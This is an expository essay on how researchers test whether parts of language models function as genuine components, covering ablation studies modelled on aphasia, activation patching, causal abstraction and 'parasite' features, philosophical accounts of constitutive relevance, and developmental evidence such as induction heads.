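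The October study, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), searched directly for damage that would produce a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise several types of aphasia, normal speech, and "model scrambles", meaning stray symbols and other failures peculiar to machines. They asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. For each target, they removed attention heads until the classifier gave that target a probability above 50%, then restored every head they could without losing the effect. They succeeded in 54 of 66 cases, including 15 of 22 for Broca's aphasia and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. In one model, they had to remove 101 heads to turn a fluent Cinderella story into broken phrases.

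On a subset of these cases, methods that chose components from the statistics of patients' transcripts, as the January study did, succeeded at most 10 times out of 42, while the search guided by the classifier succeeded 38 times. But the classifier-guided search has the same weakness as the search for small circuits. It looks for any combination of removals that produces the desired output, so the output can resemble Broca's aphasia even if no part does the job that Broca's aphasia impairs.

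Further tests in the study suggest that this happened. The sets of heads for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia typically shared 54% of the smaller set. When the damaged models answered new prompts, their language was still poor, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. Removing a part responsible for grammar should have damaged grammar in the sandwich instructions as well as in the story. A set of heads whose removal has its characteristic effect on only one prompt is a poor candidate for a component of language, although the researchers interpret the result as evidence of "discrete structural circuits" that are densely entangled.

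They had more success with intact models. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations when it read patients' transcripts and when it read normal ones, then added that difference to the model's activations as it wrote. On new prompts, the classifier recognised the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 when they damaged the same models. This shows the models represent some of what makes these transcripts distinctive. A model that has learned many styles of writing might use such a representation to imitate broken speech while every part of it works normally.

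Resemblance to a human syndrome is not good evidence that a model and a brain share a part. Different failures can cause the same symptoms, just as a cold teapot plate may have a broken heating wire or a loose plug. The syndromes also don't correspond to single parts of the brain, and Roll and colleagues caution against treating the types of aphasia as natural categories. They damaged models in 2,528 different ways, so some of the damaged models were likely to resemble a human syndrome by chance. Stronger evidence would come from a component whose job has been independently established in both systems, and whose loss causes the same specific errors in both on tasks that weren't used to find the component.

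## Replacing a component's content

Replacing a component's content can show what information it supplies, while removing the component can show only that the system needs it. Jamming the switch in the first teapot plate makes the plate overheat, but several other faults might do the same. If the switch is replaced with one from a plate that keeps milk at 60 degrees, the tea should settle at 60. Few faults would produce exactly that temperature, so that result would be good evidence that the switch sets the temperature for the whole plate.

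Researchers do something similar with neural networks by copying an activation from one run into another. They call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The source is the input that supplies the activation, and the base is the input whose processing they change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the steps with an example about landmarks:

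1. Run the model on the source, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and record the activation of the chosen component.
2. Run the model on the base, "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component's activation with the recorded one.
3. Let the later layers finish, and read the answer.

If replacing the component's content changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the component carries something that later layers use to choose the city. An ablation could also stop the model from answering "Rome", but it would rarely make the model answer "Paris".

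This one pair of inputs doesn't show whether the component carries the landmark's identity or only the city. If the same replacement in a second base, "The Colosseum is made of", changes the answer from stone to iron, the component probably carries the landmark's identity. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general problem with sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes can't separate them. They also warn that an average effect over many prompts doesn't show what the same change would have done on a particular prompt.

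### When a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for comparing a network with a simpler algorithm by intervening on both. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers. It adds the units digits, sets a variable called the carry to 1 if their sum exceeds 9 and to 0 otherwise, and then adds the carry to the sum of the tens digits.

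With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, the base has a carry of 1, because 7 + 4 = 11, and the source has a carry of 0. If we replace the base's carry with the source's, the algorithm still gives 1 as the units digit, but the tens digit becomes 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, so the answer changes from 91 to 81. A network with a component for the carry should also output 81 when that component takes its value from the source.

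In general, let the algorithm compute an inner variable v = f(x) from its input and then an output y = g(x, v). For a base b and a source s, replacing the inner variable gives

y = g(b, f(s)).

In this framework, the network implements the algorithm if, for every pair of base and source inputs, a replacement inside the network gives the same output as the matching replacement in the algorithm. Researchers can rarely test every pair, so they usually report how often the two outputs agree on a sample of pairs.

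The network is unlikely to have a neuron that represents only the carry. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a learned translation from the network's activations to a new set of coordinates. One or more of these coordinates stand for the algorithm's variables. Researchers translate the base and source activations, replace the base's value for the chosen coordinate with the source's, and translate the result back so that the network can continue. The translation must be reversible, or the last step would lose information.

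Distributed alignment search, the best-known way to find such a map, normally considers only rotations. A rotation turns the axes without stretching the space. With a single direction v of length one, swapping a coordinate changes the base activation to

h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v,

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations. The search leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts v until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Like the search for small circuits, it may therefore find something that the network doesn't normally use.

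### A swap that switches on an idle path

Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network to show how this can happen. It takes a number x, passes it to three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and computes

y = 2h₂ + h₃,

so the output equals the input. Nothing reads the first unit. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. The third unit carries the number.

Let the base be 1 and the source 5. The hidden values are then (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit from the source changes the output to 5, as expected. Swapping the value along a direction halfway between the first two units also changes the output to 5, because the formula above gives (3, 2, 1) and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit differs between the inputs, and the swap moves part of that difference into the second unit, which switches it on. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that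 this direction carries the number.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had shown that some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to avoid copying that name. The base and source contained the same names in opposite orders, so replacing the position signal should reduce the correct name's lead over the wrong one, or even reverse it.

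They used distributed alignment search at two places between the sending and receiving heads. One was the residual stream, through which the signal has to pass. The other was the hidden activation of a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute little.

| What they replaced | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
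| One direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The first two rows are reason for suspicion, because replacing the whole activation slightly increased the correct name's lead, while replacing one direction within it removed almost half of that lead. The later weights ignore at least three-quarters of this activation's dimensions. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared (third row), although that part has no effect by itself. The direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect in the same test, and further experiments supported its role in the model's normal computation.

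### Whether the illusion is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition, so the test could reject an explanation that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the replacements.

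The tiny network gives some support to the first objection. When x is 5, the activation along the misleading direction contributes 5 to the output, a direction at right angles to it within the same two units contributes −5, and the third unit contributes 5. One can say that the third unit carries the number and the other two do nothing, or that the misleading direction carries the number and everything else cancels out. Both descriptions give the same output for every possible setting of the three units, so no intervention on this layer can decide between them. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the coordinates exchanges the roles of the directions.

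They have a better case in GPT-2. Someone could redescribe the feed-forward direction as the true carrier only by mixing activations from the feed-forward layer and the residual stream, which are separate components. Their results also suggest that almost every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would contain such a direction. These layers might all contain pairs of signals that cancel perfectly, but a single signal in the residual stream is a much simpler explanation. Wu's objection does show that a direction is not necessarily misleading just because part of it lies in dimensions that later weights ignore. A network might write a useful signal partly into those dimensions, and a replacement would then copy the useful part along with the rest.

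### Maps that can fit anything

Allowing only rotations is a severe restriction, and some features may not lie along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any reversible map is allowed, then under reasonable assumptions any neural network can be matched to any algorithm.

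A sufficiently powerful map can run the algorithm itself. It can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's inner variable and put it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, it can compute the algorithm's new answer and output activations from which the later layers produce that answer. This works even if the network has no component for the variable.

Such a construction works only if the network meets three conditions. Different inputs must produce different activations, so that the map can distinguish them. The later layers must be able to produce every answer the algorithm might give, from enough different activations to keep the map reversible. The network must also give the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs, because replacing a value with itself changes nothing. These conditions are easy to meet. Researchers have argued that transformers generally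 produce different activations for different inputs, and people who want to explain how a network does a task usually choose one that does it well.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that a perfect match means nothing without an assumption about how networks encode information. A more flexible map will usually match the algorithm more accurately, and they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. Their 2026 work shows that allowing only linear maps, the obvious compromise, isn't safe either.

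### Parasite features

Suppose an English language model uses a value n to represent whether a sentence's subject is singular (−1) or plural (+1). The later layers produce "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive. Suppose we then add a neuron g that is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, but whose output connects to nothing. Adding g doesn't change the model's behavior.

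A researcher proposes the absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. To test it, the researcher uses the alignment map

(g, n) → (g, n − g)

and swaps the first coordinate. For "The man next to the counter", g = −1 and n = −1, so the new coordinates are (−1, 0). Taking the first coordinate from a sentence about a woman gives (1, 0). To translate back, we add the coordinates to recover n, which gives g = 1 and n = 1. The model now predicts "are". Changing the gender seems to have changed the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it.

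With singular subjects throughout, there are four kinds of pair:

| Base | Source | n after the swap | Verb | Verb the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | man | −1 | is | is |
| man | woman | 1 | are | are |
| woman | man | −3 | is | is |
| woman | woman | −1 | is | are |

The map passes the first three and fails the last. No alignment map could pass when the base and source are the same sentence about a woman, because the swap changes nothing and the model correctly outputs "is". By the strict definition, the model doesn't implement the rule. But testing only pairs of sentences about people of different genders would give a perfect score.

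Sutter and colleagues call the swapped coordinate a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with a causally unrelated direction that affects the output. The model may normally use both directions, the first for another task and the second to choose the verb. Parasites are therefore more general than Makelov's illusions, which require one direction that nothing in the model uses and another that is normally inactive.

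Trained maps improve on the simple one by adjusting how much a change in g changes n. If the model output "are" only when n was above 2, the swap from man to woman would fail under the simple map, because it raises n only to 1. The map (g, n − 2g) would raise it to 3. A rotation can't amplify a difference like this. With the original values, a swap along the direction halfway between g and n raises n only from −1 to 0, which is on the boundary. A rotation can still find a parasite if the inputs differ enough in g. If g were −3 or 3, the same swap would raise n to 2.

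For linear maps in general, Sutter and colleagues prove that a parasite exists if one direction cleanly separates the inputs into groups, another steers the output, and inputs within each group are similar enough. The last condition ensures that a swap within a group doesn't change the output. Their experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate the activations, then apply a linear transformation to two of the resulting coordinates, which lets them stretch the space.

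The first experiment trained maps to make the subject's gender control the verb's number in real models. Each map was trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 others. In training, a swap between sentences with subjects of the same gender counted as a success if it left the odds of a plural verb unchanged, so the map was not penalized for the result in the last row of the table. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best of the more flexible maps multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 on average, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached about 12, so restricting the search to rotations did not protect against a false link in that model. A map trained on the genuine link between the subject's number and the verb's, in another small model, multiplied the odds by about 74.

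Nobody would propose that English verbs agree with their subjects' gender. The second experiment is more worrying because it concerns the carry, which had been suggested as a plausible component in a benchmark for interpretability methods. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gets more than 99% of the two-digit additions right. Rotations had not revealed a carry in it, but the slightly more flexible maps did.

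Sutter and colleagues then tried to use the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by a number other than 10. With a target of 7, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 84. No sensible method of addition does this, yet for every target from 1 to 10, the swaps gave the intended answer at least 96.6% of the time. Success with 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model uses this feature to carry, since the method succeeds just as easily with numbers that have nothing to do with carrying.

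They also removed the two dimensions that contained the feature. The model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This loss is slightly larger than the average for random pairs, but far too small for a component that every addition with a carry depends on. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could hide a larger role, and that finding a parasite doesn't rule out a real carry elsewhere in the model, perhaps in a form that linear maps miss.

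In a third task, the model read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and had to say whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The model should get the sentiment from the adjectives, but the researchers trained a map to make the subject's topic control the answer, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On new sentences that differed in topic, the map multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37 on average.

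Plotting the output against the two coordinates helps to identify a parasite. Sutter and colleagues moved the activation to many points in this plane and recorded how the output changed. For the gender rule and the carry, the inputs differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. For genuine number agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In a real feature of this kind, ordinary inputs already differ along the direction that changes the answer, whereas in a parasite the alignment map has to connect the two directions.

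### Editing a fact and checking what follows

Overwriting an activation affects a single run. Researchers can also edit a model's weights so that it permanently gives a new answer, for instance that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. By the logic of Davies's revision test, if the model has a single component for the tower's location, editing that component should also change its answers about the tower's country and the nearby river.

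Budding relied on evidence that edits carry over to paraphrases, such as "Where can I find the Eiffel Tower?" But a paraphrase has the same answer as the original question, so a shortcut that links "Eiffel Tower" to "Rome" would pass this test without changing whatever the model uses to answer questions about countries and rivers. A much more demanding test is to ask questions whose answers should change from "France" to "Italy", or from "the Seine" to "the Tiber".

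Makelov and colleagues describe discouraging results from 2023. Other researchers found that editing one fact often failed to change logically related facts as expected. Another group found that a popular kind of edit worked even on weights where, according to other tests, the model did not store the fact. So a successful edit doesn't show where the model originally stored the fact.

The mathematics of these edits shows how this is possible. A rank-one edit, the simplest kind of change to a weight matrix W, replaces it with

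W′ = W + abᵀ.

For an activation h, the new output is Wh + (b·h)a. The vector b determines how strongly an activation triggers the edit, and a determines what the edit adds. If an interchange intervention changes "Paris" to "Rome", we can set a to the change it makes to this layer's output, and choose b so that b·h is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and close to zero for other subjects. The edit then has almost the same effect as the intervention. Makelov and colleagues showed that this works even if the intervention uses a normally idle path, so an edit can add a new route to an answer instead of changing the old one.

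The parasite features found in 2026 show how easily a change inside a model can connect an input to an unrelated output, which makes a successful edit alone harder to trust. If the edited model fails on related questions, the edit may have added a shortcut and left the real component unchanged, or the model may store "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France" separately. One could tell these apart by using an interchange intervention to replace everything the model represents about the tower. If the answers about city, country and river all change, but an edit to the city changes only the city answer, then the model probably has separate routes to these answers.

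### Changing the part and changing the whole

Biologists have long combined experiments that change a part with experiments that activate the whole system. For example, the worm *C. elegans* backs away when touched on the head. To test whether a touch neuron is part of this mechanism, a researcher can silence it and see whether the worm still backs away when touched, stimulate it and see whether the worm backs away without a touch, or touch the worm and record the neuron's activity.

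Craver's principle of mutual manipulability explains why these experiments are convincing. It says that a part's activity is relevant to the behaviour of a whole if some change to the part's activity changes the behaviour, and some change to the behaviour changes the part's activity. An interchange intervention tests only the first condition, because it changes only the part.

Several philosophers have objected that the second change, taken literally, is impossible. An ideal intervention on A, made to test whether A affects B, must not change B except through A. But the firing of the worm's neurons is part of its reversal. Anything that changes the reversal changes some of those neurons directly, so nobody can change the reversal first and then observe the effect on the neurons.

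Baumgartner and Casini (2017), in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, conclude that no single experiment can settle whether something is a constituent, even in an ideal laboratory. If an experimenter always changes the whole and the part together, the two may be correlated only because the intervention is their common cause. An ideal experiment could settle whether one thing causes another, because the experimenter can change the cause alone.

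Their alternative is the No De-Coupling theory, in which a behaviour's constituents are the smallest set of parts such that anything that changes the behaviour also changes at least one of them, however many causes researchers test. For a car cruising along a road, the set includes the running engine, the transmission and the turning wheels. The air conditioning often changes when the car stops, but it is not in the set, because anything that stops the car also changes the engine or another constituent. The theory's proponents argue that the best explanation for a connection nobody can break is that the parts make up the whole. Failed attempts to separate the parts from the whole strengthen this inference but never make it certain.

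In *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Gualtiero Piccinini replies that scientists perform such experiments all the time, so something must be wrong with the criticism. He argues that if he pushes a cart full of groceries, one push moves both, and it makes little sense to speak of two causal paths. Baumgartner and Casini count two because the whole and the part are different variables. This disagreement seems to be mostly about how to count paths, and it doesn't affect Piccinini's more useful suggestion that a researcher who changes the whole is actually changing its input and then measuring what happens inside.

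Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, develop the same idea. They treat the worm's behaviour as a process that leads from an input, the touch, to an output, the reversal. A constituent lies causally between the two. The following results together are enough to identify one:

- Inhibition: when the input occurs but the experimenter blocks the component, the output changes or fails to occur.
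- Stimulation: activating the component produces the output.
- Detection: when the input produces the output, the component is active too.
- Matching: the activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as the activity in the third, and within an overlapping range.

None of these experiments requires a whole to cause changes in its own parts. The last condition rules out effects that don't occur during the behavior being studied. For example, overstimulating a touch neuron can kill it, but brushing the worm with a hair never makes the neuron fire that fast, so the neuron's death isn't evidence about how the worm responds to touch.

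These standards can help diagnose misleading replacements in networks. In Makelov's tiny network, the swap sets the second unit to 2, but that unit is zero for every ordinary input, so the matching condition fails. A parasite can also use values that occur normally. For instance, the gender swap sets n to 1, the usual value for a plural subject. But replacing "man" with "woman" in the sentence itself doesn't change the verb, so there is no process from gender to verb that a component could be part of. The carry feature in Llama is harder to dismiss. A carry in the problem changes the feature, and changing the feature alters the answer by 10, but the inhibition test shows almost no effect.

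### Objections to the revised account

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that the revision gives up one of the main purposes of the original theory, which was to separate constituents from everything else. Blood flow in the brain increases during many mental tasks. Craver's 2007 book excludes this increase from the mechanism because preventing it doesn't stop people from doing the task. The revised tests give a sufficient condition only, so failing one of them proves nothing. (Even the book's official condition for irrelevance requires manipulation to fail in both directions, and the task does change the blood flow.)

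A component may be relevant even if intervening on it doesn't change the result being measured. Removing one of a person's kidneys may not change the concentration of the blood, because the other compensates, much as backup heads do in a language model. But if negative results never counted against a component, researchers could keep any component they liked. They therefore have to judge how likely a test was to detect the component if it had been relevant.

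Baumgartner and Casini also question what "causally between" means. If it means only that a path leads from the input to the component and another from the component to the output, two of the experiments are enough and the matching condition does no work. If it means that an influence actually travels from the input through the component to the output, all four conditions together can still give the wrong answer. They prove this with a system that has a second component, through which the influence really travels, and three background conditions:

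| Background | Does the input affect the component? | Does the component affect the output? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no |

An experimenter could run the inhibition test in the first background, the stimulation test in the second and the detection test in the third. Every test would succeed with matching values, even though the input never affects the output through this component.

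Baumgartner and Casini point out that keeping the background fixed and blocking the other path would reveal the mistake. This is difficult with a living animal but much easier with a neural network, because a researcher can run the same model on the same input as often as necessary, change only one activation each time, and hold the other paths at their original values. The same requirement matters for interchange interventions, because a component may respond to the source's content in one kind of sentence and affect the answer in another without ever passing that content on in either.

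The two sides also disagree about stable parts, such as the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Pedalling can't move the bicycle without the bracket, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and changing the bracket can't drive the bicycle along a flat road. Craver and colleagues consider the bracket a constituent that their tests can't detect. Baumgartner and Casini exclude it because it isn't causally between the pedals and the bicycle's movement, and they warn that counting every necessary condition as a constituent would mean counting gravity too.

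The bracket is clearly a distinct structure with a job, so an account of real parts that excludes it seems too strict. The bracket also shows a limit of the replacement method. If a component of a network has the same value on every input, copying that value from a source into a base changes nothing, even if the network would perform badly without the component. Ablation can detect such a component by setting it to a value it never normally takes.

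## Evidence from learning and development

Learning changes components in both people and networks, and these changes last longer than those made by an interchange intervention, which affects only a single run. If one structure serves many behaviours, those behaviours should appear together when the structure forms and change together when the learner revises it. In Evans's language, for example, a speaker who learns a new name should immediately understand sentences that combine it with any predicate she knows.

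### Nineteen values that fix a hundred

Suppose a learner has to give a number for each pairing of ten names with ten predicates. Each number is the sum of a name term and a predicate term:

v(n, p) = a(n) + f(p).

Pick one name, n₁, and one predicate, p₁, and show the learner every pair that contains either. That makes 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 pairs, because one pair contains both. The other 81 values now follow from

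v(n, p) = v(n, p₁) + v(n₁, p) − v(n₁, p₁).

If v(n₁, p₁) = 7, v(n₂, p₁) = 9 and v(n₁, p₂) = 4, then v(n₂, p₂) must be 9 + 4 − 7 = 6. The choice of pairs matters, because someone who has seen 90 pairs, but none with the tenth name, can't work out any of that name's values. A learner with a list needs all hundred pairs.

Getting the other 81 right is strong evidence that the learner isn't relying on a list of unrelated entries. Even a learner who had narrowed each value to two possibilities would guess all 81 correctly only about once in 2 × 10²⁴ attempts.

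But this success doesn't show that the learner stores ten name terms and ten predicate terms. A learner could store whole pairs and do the sum above for each new pair. Once it has stored enough pairs, it can reach the same answer in many ways, and no single entry underlies everything it knows about n₂. Another learner might use the pattern once to fill in a table of a hundred values and then look up every answer, in which case it learned as if it had separate terms but now stores a list.

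Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith describe a similar possibility for reading in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?* (2002). A memory for whole words could produce the right sound for an invented word such as "nog" if the word partly activated "nod" and "dog", even though pronouncing it seems to require rules about letters. Conversely, a program that Coltheart and colleagues designed to learn only the regular rules of English spelling also learned to pronounce 5 of the 47 exceptions in its training set.

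### Children who grew up differently

Some children who have never had a brain injury read like the adult patients with surface or phonological dyslexia. The psychologist Christine Temple wrote in 1997 that a neuropsychologist could not tell from the data which were the adults and which were the children. Many researchers inferred that both groups lack the same component, which an injury destroyed in the adults and which never formed properly in the children.

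Steven Pinker made a similar argument about past tenses. Children with specific language impairment seemed to have trouble with the regular rule, "add -ed", while children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, seemed to have trouble with exceptions such as "went". Pinker called this pattern a "genetic double dissociation". A larger study later found that the Williams result came from delayed language, since all children master exceptions later than regular verbs. After allowing for the delay, the study found that children with Williams syndrome had no special difficulty with exceptions but were less likely than others to extend the rule to new verbs.

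The inference from such children to normal components assumes that when one component fails to develop, the rest still develop normally. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith call this assumption Residual Normality. Annette Karmiloff-Smith had challenged it in 1998, arguing that genes don't directly specify high-level components such as a module for grammar. In her view, the brain's divisions emerge as a child learns, so a brain that starts out differently may end up with different divisions, rather than the normal ones with one missing. Karmiloff-Smith's lecture *The clue is in the genes . . . or is it?* (2002) makes the same point about adult patients, whose brains had already specialised before the damage.

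Her best-known example was Williams syndrome. People with the condition have trouble with spatial tasks but score in the normal range on standard tests of face recognition, which suggested that their system for faces was intact. Closer study found that they did better with faces they could identify from a single feature than with faces that required them to attend to how the features were arranged. Other people showed no such difference, so people with Williams syndrome were reaching normal scores by doing the task in an unusual way.

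Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith used neural networks to compare early and late damage directly. Their first network learned the past tenses of 500 artificial verbs, 410 of them regular. The researchers damaged some copies before or throughout training and others afterwards:

| Damage | Before or throughout training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of connections cut to lower the score on regular verbs to about 90% | 80% | 2.5% |
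| Random noise in the hidden units | a level of 0.2 prevents all learning | a level of 0.7 still leaves some correct answers |
| Making units respond more sharply | little effect | exceptions fall from 100% to 30% correct |

Losing connections does more harm to a trained network, which loses what it has already stored, than to an untrained one, which can still learn with the connections it has left. Noise does more harm when it is present from the start, because a network that never receives a clean signal has nothing reliable to learn from. Even where early and late damage looked alike, the details differed. One group of networks with noise throughout training got 90% of regular verbs and 69% of exceptions correct, compared with 87% and 79% when noise was added later.

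A second network had two routes, a direct one from input to output and an indirect one through 20 hidden units. With training, the direct route came to matter more for regular verbs and the indirect one for exceptions, though neither specialised completely. When the researchers damaged one route before training, the other took over part of its work. They also built a version with Residual Normality by training each route on only one kind of verb. After early damage to the indirect route, both versions did poorly on exceptions and well on regular verbs, to much the same degree. The good performance came from a normal direct route in the version with Residual Normality, but from two abnormal routes working together in the other. The researchers therefore could not tell from the symptoms alone whether a normal part had survived.

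Residual Normality is more plausible when one component can't do another's job. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith mention a model of how infants reach for objects, in which one route processes an object's appearance and the other its location. An object's shape is almost no help in working out its location, so neither route could replace the other. Similarly, in colour vision, the König hypothesis is in effect Residual Normality for people born without one cone pigment, and it is plausible because their other cones can't learn to make the missing pigment.

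The simulations show that compensation is possible, but not that it happens in any particular child. Temple and Harald Clahsen replied in *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2002) that no developmental disorder provides evidence of a fundamentally different architecture, and the available evidence favours Residual Normality. Müller (2002), in *Weak evidence for a strong case against modularity in developmental disorders*, thought that neuroscience had already discredited the assumption, and was disappointed that Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith hadn't chosen better evidence. *Commentary on Thomas* objects that contrasting deficits don't generally justify inferring modules in adults either. The face example still gives reason not to treat a normal test score as proof of a normal component.

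### Circuits that appear suddenly

Researchers can save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, which they can't do with a child's brain. The best-known discovery from comparing checkpoints concerns induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked in 34 transformers.

An induction head helps a model repeat a sequence. If "Ada Lovelace" has already occurred in a passage and the model reads "Ada" again, the head attends to the token that followed the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the one before it.

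Olsson and colleagues measured how strongly each head behaved this way on repeated sequences of random tokens. They also tracked how much a model benefits from context by subtracting its loss at the 50th token of a passage from its loss at the 500th, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If the loss is 2.9 at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means that context helps more.

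Both measures changed abruptly and together early in training, in a window that Barez and colleagues put at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. One-layer models never went through this change. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, one-layer models went through it too, and deeper models did so earlier. They concluded that induction heads might be responsible for most of a model's ability to learn from context. They called the evidence strong and causal for small models without feed-forward layers, but mainly correlational for large models.

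A part can form gradually even when behaviour changes abruptly. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) examined a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised its training examples. Much later it suddenly began to solve new ones, a delayed improvement known as grokking. It ended up turning each number into a rotation and combining the rotations. On a clock, 9 hours is 270° and 5 hours is 150°, which add up to 420°. That is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

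The network used several such rotations at different speeds, or frequencies. Once the researchers knew which frequencies mattered, they went back to earlier checkpoints and measured the loss in two ways. For the restricted loss, they kept only the important frequencies to test how well the rotations worked alone. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies to test how well the network did without them. Both losses changed steadily before the sudden improvement on new examples. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes three phases of learning in this network, each with continuous progress on some measure. The method can trace a known part back through training, but someone has to understand how the finished network works first.

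Gradual growth can also look sudden when a behaviour needs several parts at once. Singh, Moskovitz and Hill (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held some activations fixed throughout training and identified three smaller circuits whose interaction drives the formation of induction heads. If a behaviour's strength is the product of three parts' strengths, it is only 0.125 when each part is at 0.5, but about 0.73 when each reaches 0.9. We therefore can't tell from a sharp rise whether one part has just formed or several have been growing for some time.

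### Keeping a component from forming

Induction heads and other ways of using context might appear together because both depend on the amount of training. Similarly, children tend to lose their first milk teeth at about the age when they learn to read, but losing teeth doesn't help them read. To find out whether induction heads contribute to the other ways of using context, researchers have to change how one develops and see what happens to the other.

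*Patterning* (2026) first showed that training data can control whether induction heads form in a small two-layer model. Wang and Murfet identified the tokens whose influence on training was most closely linked to these heads, then changed how much those tokens counted. Counting them four times as much made induction heads form sooner, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two. Giving them no weight almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. They trained four models in each condition.

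They also influenced which rule Li's bracket networks learned. Adding strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end made the nesting rule harder to learn, although both rules reject such strings. All 100 networks trained on this data learned the counting rule. Another set of strings moved more networks towards nesting. Wang and Murfet had predicted that it would do this by making counting harder, but it made nesting easier instead.

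Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, suppressed copying during training to see what else would be lost. They trained two billion-parameter models, one normally and one with a method called HAPAX. Under HAPAX, a token didn't count towards the loss if it and the token before it had already occurred together in the passage. If a passage repeated "Ada Lovelace", for example, the model got no reward for predicting the second "Lovelace" by copying the first. This removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss. After 5,000 training steps, the normal model repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded from the loss at random, scored 93.5%, so the drop in copying wasn't just due to training on fewer tokens.

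Next, Şahin and colleagues gave the models 34 tasks that require more than simple copying. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for instance, the model should produce "Cairo". The HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. On some tasks, the right answer also appeared among the examples, so a model could copy it. When the answer did not appear there, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same point in training.

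By Olsson's measure, however, the HAPAX model got worse at using context as training went on. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the normal model no longer showed a sudden improvement. The original jump had mostly reflected copying, which is useful at many positions in ordinary text.

Karmiloff-Smith's objection applies here too. A model trained without a reward for copying differs from a normal model in more than its missing induction heads, and it may have learned another way to do the tasks. Şahin and colleagues partly address this by showing that heads already known to matter for such tasks in normal models still developed, and still mattered, under HAPAX. Their experiment is good evidence that these abilities can develop without the sudden formation of induction heads, but weaker evidence about how much a normal model uses induction heads once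 it has them. The suppression was also incomplete, since one of the model's 128 heads still strongly matched earlier sequences, compared with 12 in the normal model.

Sometimes a component does develop independently of the rest. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer that had to recall which label went with an item. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training could change its weights in only 19 independent ways. Three of these changes became large, and together they formed an induction head. One linked each label to its item, another found the label for the item in question, and the third sent that label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only those three changes, the head still formed, slightly sooner than when all 19 were allowed. This is an example of Residual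 Normality in a network, though the network was very simple and the data were artificial.

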